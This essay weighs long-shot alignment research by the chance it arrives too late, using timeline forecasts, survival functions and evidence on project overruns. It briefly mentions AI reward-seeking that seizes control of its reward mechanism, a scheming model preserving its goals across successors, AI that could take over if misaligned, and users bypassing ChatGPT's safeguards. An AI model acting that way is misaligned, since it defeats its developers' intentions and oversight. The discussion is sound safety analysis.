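# Discounting Long-Shot Alignment Research by the Chance It Arrives Too Late

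## Long-shot alignment programmes and the problem of arriving too late

Some AI safety research helps within months, but some would become fully useful only after decades, and the AI systems it concerns may exist long before then. One example of the slower kind is whole-brain emulation, the attempt to run a working copy of a brain on a computer. Some of its supporters hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. The physician Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s, about twenty years off, and allows that it could take 20 to 50 years more. AI that transforms the world may arrive within five years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.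 If so, an emulation project could finish on time and still come long after the change its founders wanted to prepare for.

An alignment programme that will probably finish too late can still be worth starting. Nobody knows when the AI it is meant to make safe will arrive, and if an approach could solve most of the safety problem, even a modest chance of finishing in time might justify the cost. A funder or researcher needs a discount, which is the share of a programme's value to subtract for the chance that it arrives too late.

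### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend. This is difficult partly because the goal developers specify tends to differ from the one they had in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that learns from human approval, which may earn more reward by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers it than by doing what people wish.

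Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some rough signs that AI has reached this point: it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chooses this threshold because it matters most for planning. Plans that bear fruit after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, so most people would want theirs to succeed before then.

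In this field, timelines are probability distributions over the date when transformative AI arrives. Someone with short timelines puts most of the probability on the next few years, and someone with long timelines puts most of it decades away. Ord's distribution is too broad for either label.

The deadline for a piece of research is the last moment at which it can still affect the outcome it was meant to affect. This can differ from the arrival of transformative AI, which people often treat as the deadline for everything. For example, a safety method for one particular design of AI has to be ready when engineers build that design, whatever other systems exist by then.

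A long-shot programme, or moonshot, combines a low chance of success, a long expected duration and a very large benefit if it works. The low odds and the long duration are separate traits. Ord lists many investments that take years to produce results, such as completing a doctorate, founding an organisation and rising through the ranks of a government, and several of these are not very likely to fail outright. They too could come too late, but this risk affects long shots most because they take decades.

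### Three slow programmes

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define whole-brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. This is a stricter test than imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical essay, describes two hopes for safety, that emulations could lead to transformative AI with better alignment properties or that they could multiply trusted human thinkers during a critical period. Progress is slow because researchers must record the activity of living brains, map the wiring of dead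 ones slice by slice, and fit a model to both. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings capture only about half of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work much, since the chemistry and physics of handling tissue limit how fast many steps can go. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic composites of many brains, which would put copies of particular trusted people later still.

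Safety research for brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) prepares for a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. Steven Byrnes, in *My AGI safety research* (2025), guesses that language models will plateau before they reach AGI, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex. The desires of such a system would grow out of its reward function, the code that scores what happens to it as good or bad. Byrnes writes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the wrong code would make the AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and that no one knows what the right code is. The programme would produce clear explanations and workable designs for developers who reach that point and do not know what to write. The work is slow because researchers have little to experiment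 on, whereas questions in neuroscience come with a mass of existing evidence. Byrnes compares a year of work on the alignment problem to wading through waist-deep mud.

Formal guarantees would replace the testing that developers now rely on with mathematical proof. The design that Dalrymple and colleagues describe has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification so far as the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, in America and elsewhere, collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The mathematics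 is hard to write, because proving that an AI will not harm anyone requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and a world model good enough to predict which actions cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the possible approaches to world modelling, and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

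Safety work on current language models brings benefits much sooner, within months. Testers look for concrete cases of unsafe behaviour before a model's release, and the developer corrects them or holds the model back. But this work gives weaker assurance of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its launch, despite months of detailed evaluation. Byrnes worries that lessons from language models may not carry over to brain-like AGI, because it would have more in common with the game-playing systems of the 2010s.

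None of this requires an all-or-nothing choice. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour the ambitious route, still recommend an "anytime" portfolio of cheap and expensive techniques, because no one knows when AI will cross each threshold of danger. The discount for lateness therefore mostly affects how much of the money and how many of the careers should go to work that needs decades.

### Failing, being ignored and being late

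The most familiar risk of long-shot research is technical failure, which extra years cannot prevent if the problem has no solution. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says that both of his general plans for aligning brain-like AGI have severe issues, which may or may not be solvable.

A successful programme can also go unused. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that solving the technical problems is not enough unless the world adopts the solutions, and that developers have an incentive to disregard a costly safety measure. Finishing the research early does not remove that incentive.

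Lateness is the separate risk that the method works and developers would have been willing to use it, but the decisive systems were already running before it was ready. The discount covers only this risk.

In practice, concerns about lateness and adoption arise together and take some care to separate. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, changed the course of its programme on formal guarantees, and its director, Nora Ammann, gives two separate reasons in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The first reason concerns lateness, and the second mainly concerns adoption, although the word "timely" means that it also involves some concern about lateness.

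The distinction matters because more staff or better tools may bring a finishing date forward, but they won't persuade a developer who does not want the result. There is also a risk of counting lateness twice. Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal a 2 per cent chance of success, having privately reasoned that it could never be ready before AGI. If someone else then multiplies that 2 per cent by the chance of finishing in time, they discount the proposal for lateness again.

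### The expected-value product

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a long-shot programme, it is roughly the payoff times the chance of technical success times the chance that the results arrive in time.

Each factor must be defined strictly for the multiplication to be valid. The payoff is the good that the programme would do if it worked and was ready in time, reduced by the chance that nobody would want to use it. The chance of technical success is the probability that the approach works if researchers get as long as they need. The on-time probability is the chance that a programme that does work will finish, and reach the systems or decisions that matter, before its deadline. This probability accounts for the lead time, the interval between finishing a piece of research and its use.

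In Forethought's essay, Ord gives the example of a book on the risks of AI. Such a book takes about five years to have real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it into print and wait a year or more for it to influence anyone. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have if it were certain to arrive in time, a mild discount for a project many people would dismiss as too slow.

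For programmes that need decades, the discount for arriving too late can decide whether to fund them. In an invented example, a long shot would be worth 1,000 units, with a 5 per cent chance of technical success and a 30 per cent chance of being on time. Its expected value is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 15 units. A modest project would be worth 20 units, with a 60 per cent chance of success and a 95 per cent chance of being on time, so its expected value is lower, at 11.4 units. If the long shot's chance of being on time is only 10 per cent, its expected value drops to 5 units and the modest project is clearly better, even though the long shot's chance of technical success has not changed. The two projects are equal when the long shot's chance of being on time is about 23 per cent, so an evaluator who is unsure whether the true figure is 10 or 30 per cent does not yet know which to fund.

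To estimate that probability for a real programme, the evaluator needs one distribution for when the deadline falls and another for how long the research and its adoption will take. The evaluator then has to combine them, allowing for AI speeding up the research itself. The product then needs two corrections. First, research that is unfinished at the deadline may still be worth something, in which case counting every late programme as zero is too harsh. Second, the good done by a unit of effort, known as leverage, may differ between timeline scenarios, so worlds in which AI arrives late may deserve more or less weight than their probability alone would give them.

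### Who reasons this way

Large philanthropic funders already use the first part of the product. Coefficient Giving says that it doesn't inherently prefer low-risk or high-risk grants, and that it expects some to have no impact while a few successes account for a disproportionate share of the good. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. AI safety adds the chance that the work arrives too late, which such funders can often give little weight in other fields. A vaccine that comes ten years late still protects people from then on, but a method for aligning the first transformative systems may be of little use once those systems are in control.

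Researchers face the same question when they choose a field, but they have less room to spread the risk. Byrnes describes work on brain-like AGI as a hedge, because nobody knows what form AGI will take. On this view, different people should prepare for different forms, and far fewer people work on this one than on language models. Schons came to brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would help, given the speed of AI development. Ord nearly did not write an earlier book, *The Precipice*, for fear that AGI was too close. There turned out to be time, and Ord now thinks the same fear carried too much weight in later decisions about whether to write another. One book that came out in time is weak evidence about the odds, but it does show that treating a possible deadline as certain can lead people to give up work they have time to finish.

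Programme directors have to revise the estimate while the work is under way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who ran the programme before Ammann, explained that it changed course partly because there was less time before AI changes society, so it had to make an impact sooner.

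## When transformative AI will arrive, and which deadline counts

Estimating a programme's chance of finishing in time requires a forecast of its deadline. Published forecasts of transformative AI differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events. Many also give only a single date, such as a median. A programme that needs twenty years will finish in time only if the deadline is at least twenty years away, and a median alone isn't enough to estimate the chance of that.

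### Survival functions and hazard rates

The survival function is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by a given date. It starts at 100 per cent and can only fall. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2032, survival to 2032 is 70 per cent. The median is the date when survival reaches 50 per cent, and an 80 per cent interval usually runs from the date when survival reaches 90 per cent to the date when it reaches 10 per cent.

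The hazard rate is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that the deadline has not arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, that chance is 59 per cent after five years, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty.

Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. In the Forethought essay, Ord uses an early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord splits the forecast by US presidential term, with 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for everything later. The chance that such AI has not yet arrived is therefore 72 per cent in January 2029, 37 per cent in January 2033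 and 24 per cent in January 2037.

Survival falls from 72 to 37 per cent over the four years from January 2029, a hazard rate of about 15 per cent a year. Over the next four years it falls to 24 per cent, or about 10 per cent a year. A falling hazard rate makes sense because if AI still lags behind top experts in 2033, after many more years of heavy investment, the problem is probably harder than it looked.

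This matters a great deal for slow research. If the 15 per cent rate continued, survival to January 2047 would be about 4 per cent, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast left about 10 per cent even for dates after 2050.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In its November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast two events. They expect the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, so the chance that it has not arrived by the start of 2028 is also 35 to 65 per cent.

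Two founders of Google DeepMind expect something similar. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis forecasts AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he proposes an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to derive general relativity. In November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that "minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028. That would leave a 35 per cent chance of survival, meaning that minimal AGI has not arrived, at the start of 2028, though minimal AGI may fall well short of transforming civilisation. Hassabis gave no probability for his forecast, so it provides no survival figure.

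Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* pools the predictions of about 1,900 forecasters, and the current estimate is 15 April 2030. The system must be a single unified piece of software that meets several criteria. According to the copy of the rules on Manifold, another prediction site, it must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass this test without changing civilisation. In late October 2025 the median estimate was about three years later, in June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045.

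Ord's forecast for transformative AI itself has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord published these figures in March 2026 and still held to them in July.

The table converts the forecasts into the chance that the event will not have happened by about 2, 5, 10 and 20 years after December 2026. Figures marked ≈ are interpolated, assuming a constant hazard between the forecaster's published points. The figures are not adjusted for the months that have passed since each forecast.

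| Forecast | Event | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | End of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | below 35–65% | not given | not given | not given |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | First general AI system | ≈65% | ≈40% | ≈ under 25% | not given |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% | ≈42% | 24% | ≈13% |
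| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | ≈91% | ≈76% | ≈55% | ≈43% |

The Metaculus row is the roughest because only its median is current. The other figures assume that the distribution has kept its October 2025 shape and shrunk in proportion. For Lifland and colleagues, the table gives only an upper limit for the end of 2028, since survival must be lower then than it was a year earlier. If their hazard rate stayed constant, survival would be 14 to 45 per cent at that date. Extending the same rate to 2046 would put survival close to zero, but that would mean trusting the rate for many years after it had already proved wrong.

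The differences between forecasts matter most in the last column. Moving from Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast to Ord's raises a two-year project's chance of being on time by about a quarter, but more than triples the chance for a twenty-year project.

### Ord's case for broad timelines, and a reply

Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, for two reasons. The first is that many well-informed people have studied the question and reached different answers, often using evidence from different fields. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think an equally capable colleague is very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord says this happens half the time.

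The second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27 per cent chance of the event happening by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The long right tail puts the median later than the peak, so two people who quote different years may be describing the same distribution. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely, but their distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped considerably. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to average the three.

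On this view, uncertainty does not justify picking a convenient date. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

Evidence since March 2026 is the main reason to hold a narrower distribution, with much more weight on the next few years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher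 fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

Past forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. This weakens Ord's first argument, because a colleague who has repeatedly expected too little progress deserves less weight than one who has not.

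But neither finding removes the long tail. Several of the extrapolations rely on evidence from one company, and some on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. A model that gave a probability of under 4 per cent to what happened three months later also needs wide margins of error in both directions. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways, later after 2023 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

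Todd's comparison tests predictions about the next year or two, whereas the tail depends on whether something essential is still missing. Ord points out that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Many of the recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and reward the ones that work, which it can't do for running a business. Nardo (2026) adds, in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, that the course of AI increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. The people who predicted AI's technical progress have found these much harder to foresee, and better technical forecasting cannot remove that uncertainty.

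The new evidence justifies moving a lot of probability to the years before 2030, but it is much less informative about how to divide the rest among later years, which is nearly all that matters for a slow programme. If an evaluator gives half the weight to Ord's distribution and half to a forecast with almost no chance of transformative AI arriving after 2046, the chance that it has not arrived by 2046 is a little over 20 per cent. If Ord's distribution gets only a quarter of the weight, the chance is about 11 per cent. Whether the rest of the probability falls in 2027 or 2029 hardly changes either figure.

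### Which event is the deadline

These forecasts cover several events that could come years apart, so a research programme may be too late for one but in time for another.

The earliest candidate for the deadline is the automation of AI research, which begins with coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose one or the other for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher would then automate the rest of AI research. The automation of AI research is the relevant deadline for methods meant to align systems that design their own successors. Ord warns that a scheming model could preserve its goals in the next model, so that a single failure compromises a line of increasingly powerful systems. If a method arrives after that, there may be no developer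 able to apply it.

Most forecasts are about when human-level AI, or AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, will arrive. Its arrival is the natural deadline for research whose benefits depend on human experts still doing most of the important thinking. The economy may take longer to change. Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system could need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience and trust that senior roles require.

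Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a later deadline, though perhaps only slightly later. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which it arrives after about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. Research on controlling superintelligence could still be useful after AI research is automated, if the earlier systems are safe enough to work with and people still decide what to build.

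The last irreversible choice may come before or after any of these. It could be a design choice, such as which reward function to give a brain-like AGI, and might be made long after language models have changed the world. It could also be a policy choice. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Security against that theft has to be in place before the company has anything to steal, even if the AI does no damage for another year.

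Ord's threshold for transformative AI is a sensible default when a programme lacks a more specific target. But an evaluator who can name the decision the research is meant to change should use the date of that decision. Using the arrival of human-level AI as the deadline for all research would make work on self-improving systems look more timely than it is, and could lead evaluators to wrongly dismiss work on designs that engineers will build later.

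### Lead time

Research has to be ready some time before the event it is meant to influence. Developers need to learn about a new method, test it on their own systems and build it into their training. If the method changes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, it has to be ready before that stage begins. A new law or treaty can take much longer to put in place than a new training method.

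If a programme finishes at time t and needs a lead time L, the relevant survival probability is the one at t + L. For example, if researchers finish a method at the end of 2031 and developers need three years to adopt it, the relevant date is the end of 2034. Those three years reduce the method's chance of being in time from 76 per cent to about 63 per cent on Ord's forecast, and from about 42 per cent to 30 per cent on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast.

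Each year of lead time reduces the remaining chance that a method arrives in time by a fraction equal to that year's hazard rate. Preparing developers in advance to use the method can therefore be worth as much as finishing it sooner, and may be easier when the research cannot go any faster.

### How slowdowns move the deadline

The deadline also depends on what companies and governments do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, Amodei announced some first steps. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60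 to 90 days.

A six-week delay to one training run moves the deadline by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research and development continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply to one model after another. In the same modelling, 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by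 only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day one. These delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. All these figures depend on one group's model, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions.

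Delays of days or months make almost no difference to a slow programme. If the deadline has a constant 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after twenty years is 12.2 per cent. A three-day delay leaves that figure unchanged to one decimal place, and a 126-day delay raises it to 12.6 per cent. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That may be true of safety work that is already close to use, but a two-year delay would raise the twenty-year figure only to 15 per cent. A ten-year delay would raise it to 35 per cent, so a deadline forecast for a programme this long needs a separate estimate of how likely a very long halt is. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 leaves out that possibility because it assumes no substantial slowdown.

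## How long ambitious research programmes take

To estimate a programme's chance of finishing in time, an evaluator also needs a probability distribution for how long the research will take. The researchers' own plan is a natural starting point, but research usually takes longer than planned. There is good evidence about the size of the overrun for ordinary projects, but far less for research.

### The planning fallacy

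The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan, while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on real work. The researchers asked 37 psychology students in Canada, all in the final semester of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The average best estimate was 34 days, and the average thesis took 55 or 56. Only 30 per cent of the students finished by the date they had estimated. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could. The averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later, when the records ended.

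Students who predicted a longer wait generally did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, so a plan still helps identify which projects are bigger. But the errors are mostly underestimates.

In a second experiment, about 100 students predicted how long they would take to finish everyday tasks they meant to complete within a week. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average, against a prediction of 5.8. The students had been 74 per cent sure of meeting their predictions, but 37 per cent of them did. Some knew in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy, and this made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient.

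To find the source of the optimism, the researchers asked another group to think aloud while predicting. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 per cent about what might go wrong, and 7 per cent about how earlier tasks had gone. When a different group had to connect their past experience to the new prediction, the bias disappeared.

Deadlines also helped students finish, but not predict when they would. In the second experiment, four out of five students with an external deadline met it, even though most missed their own earlier prediction. A research team trying to finish before transformative AI arrives can't count on the same effect, because nobody knows when that will be.

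### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished forecasts based on a project's details (the inside view) from forecasts based on how long similar projects took (the outside view). Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of comparable completed projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and uses it to adjust the new plan.

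The British transport ministry has used the method since 2004. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reports that 133 rail projects from around the world had a median schedule overrun of 20 per cent, and that one in five overran by more than 61 per cent. A planner who will accept a one-in-five chance of being late should therefore add 61 per cent to the schedule, which turns five years into about eight.

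*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) illustrates the method with an experience of Kahneman's that shows how it might work for intellectual projects. Kahneman was on a team of academics in Israel who were writing a school curriculum and expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then tried to remember how similar teams had fared. About 40 per cent had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert already knew all this when he made an optimistic forecast a few minutes earlier. The team carried on and took eight years.

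People sometimes give low estimates on purpose, as well as out of honest optimism. In Flyvbjerg's *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), an engineer explains that cost estimates always came out too low because with the true figures "nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and expects it to matter most for large projects that need political approval. Scientists who compete for very large grants have a similar incentive to understate how long their work will take, so an evaluator should trust a date in a funding proposal less than one the same scientists would give in private.

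### How late projects run

Flyvbjerg's database held more than 16,000 projects by 2023. According to Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), a talk by Flyvbjerg's co-author, a little under half came in on budget and 8.5 per cent came in both on budget and on time. The second figure understates how many finished on time, because it excludes punctual projects that overspent. The British figures for lateness alone are less severe, with between five and seven in ten of the rail, road, bridge and tunnel, building and IT projects finishing late and the median IT project finishing on schedule.

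The bigger danger is in the tail, the small share of projects that run extremely late. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, had planned and actual schedules for 962 IT projects. The overruns fitted a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that ran more than 8 per cent late, the chance of taking more than x times the planned duration is

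(x / 1.08)^−2.3

Among IT projects that run late, an estimated 24 per cent take more than twice the planned time and 3 per cent take more than five times. If about half of all IT projects run late, roughly one in eight takes more than twice as long as planned. Cost overruns have an even heavier tail than schedule overruns.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these extremes arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one spreads to the rest. They simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no links and two were linked to dozens of others. One component in each project ran over cost, and the overrun spread along the links. The initial overruns were spread evenly over a range, but the project totals followed a power law. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers chose the links and assumed that each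 overrun passed on at full size. The mechanism is at least plausible for research, where one unreliable instrument can spoil several years of work by people who never used it.

### Do these figures apply to research?

Builders and software firms mostly know how to make what they have promised, so their overruns should be a lower limit for research that still has to find its method. The IT figures understate overruns even for IT, because they exclude cancelled projects and because the firms that shared their records were probably better run than those that refused.

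The British report adds that reference class forecasting beats other methods only if the past projects are similar, large enough and numerous enough. It suggests that 20 to 30 are sufficient, but nobody has finished even one emulation of a human brain.

Flyvbjerg would reply that people always say their project is unique. Managers overestimate how unusual their projects are, which lets them ignore the delays on other projects, and IT project managers who think their project is unique perform significantly worse than others. Even the leaders of the Apollo programme refused to treat a Moon landing as a special case. They told their engineers that it was wrong to assume everything would work and doubled the engineers' first cost estimate from 10 to 20 billion dollars, and the programme came in on budget.

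But the Apollo leaders' reason for rejecting uniqueness was that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. Where that is true of a research programme, Flyvbjerg's argument holds and the evaluator should use the outside view. It is true of scanning a great deal of brain tissue with microscopes that already work, but not of writing a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI care about people, because no one yet knows what a correct answer looks like.

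The best existing guide to research may be an older and smaller sample of 106 software development projects, because writing new software involves more discovery than laying a railway. In a study cited by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, these projects on average took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took about eight times as long. However, all the projects came from one company.

### Three very large programmes

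The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the sequence of human DNA in 15 years. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is taking longer than planned. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in about 2016. The current schedule, from 2024, has research starting in 2034, 28 years after the agreement.

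The Human Brain Project, funded largely by the European Union, ran for its intended ten years, from 2013 to 2023. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said that it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project spent €607 million and produced brain atlases, thousands of papers and a set of shared research tools, but no such simulation. Anyone whose plans depended on the simulation would have been left without it, even though the project ended on schedule. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* quotes the consortium's 2012 goal, which was only to "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research, and the project did much better by that standard. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as finishing before judging whether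 a programme finished on time.

The genome project was unusual partly because it started with a known method. Chemists could already sequence DNA, and the job was to do it far more cheaply and on a far larger scale. Laboratories could also work in parallel, each on its own stretch of DNA, and anyone could measure progress by counting the letters read. Even so, the project's definition of completion was somewhat generous. It left out about 8 per cent of the genome, which the methods of the time could not handle, and a different group published nearly all of the missing part only in 2022.

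ITER has a measurable end point and fairly well understood physics, but its parts have to fit together in one machine. In November 2026 engineers lowered a 1,400-tonne module, the seventh of nine, between two already in place, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). A second crew could do little to speed up a step like that. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that assembly was almost six months ahead of schedule in July. That was the 2024 schedule, and assembly was about 18 years behind the first one, so a reference class built from revised plans would make ITER look like a success.

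The Human Brain Project had much work going on in parallel, but no known method for reaching its most famous goal and no agreed way to measure progress towards it. The neuroscientist David Hansel complained that the goal was basically "to understand the brain". Another neuroscientist, Timothy O'Leary, doubted that the project would have won its funding without a ridiculously ambitious goal, which is close to what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

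Three cases can't establish a rule, and there are other explanations. The genome project had a private competitor from 1998, for instance, and the Human Brain Project lost much of its early time to disputes over its management. Still, an evaluator can look for known methods, parallel work and a measurable end point in a proposal before any results exist.

### Problems with no known method

Mathematics has rare records of how long it takes to solve problems that nobody knew how to solve when they were posed. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and last updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the waiting times closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about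 a 6 per cent chance of being settled within ten years and 11 per cent within twenty.

The method has one advantage over the IT data: it counts conjectures that are still open. The list itself is less reliable. People may remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make the waits look too long, or because somebody solved it, which would make old conjectures look too easy. The curve also has few data points for the longest waits, so it could easily be wrong there.

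AI has since shortened the time needed to solve some mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of a set of research problems called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. A half-life measured up to 2020 is therefore too pessimistic for mathematics today, but it may still apply to fields where progress depends on slow experiments.

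Owen Cotton-Barratt takes a more general approach in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The essay covers one-off problems whose difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Roughly, a problem qualifies if no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than a 30 per cent probability. Dividing such a problem into smaller questions may not help much, because one of them can contain nearly all the difficulty.

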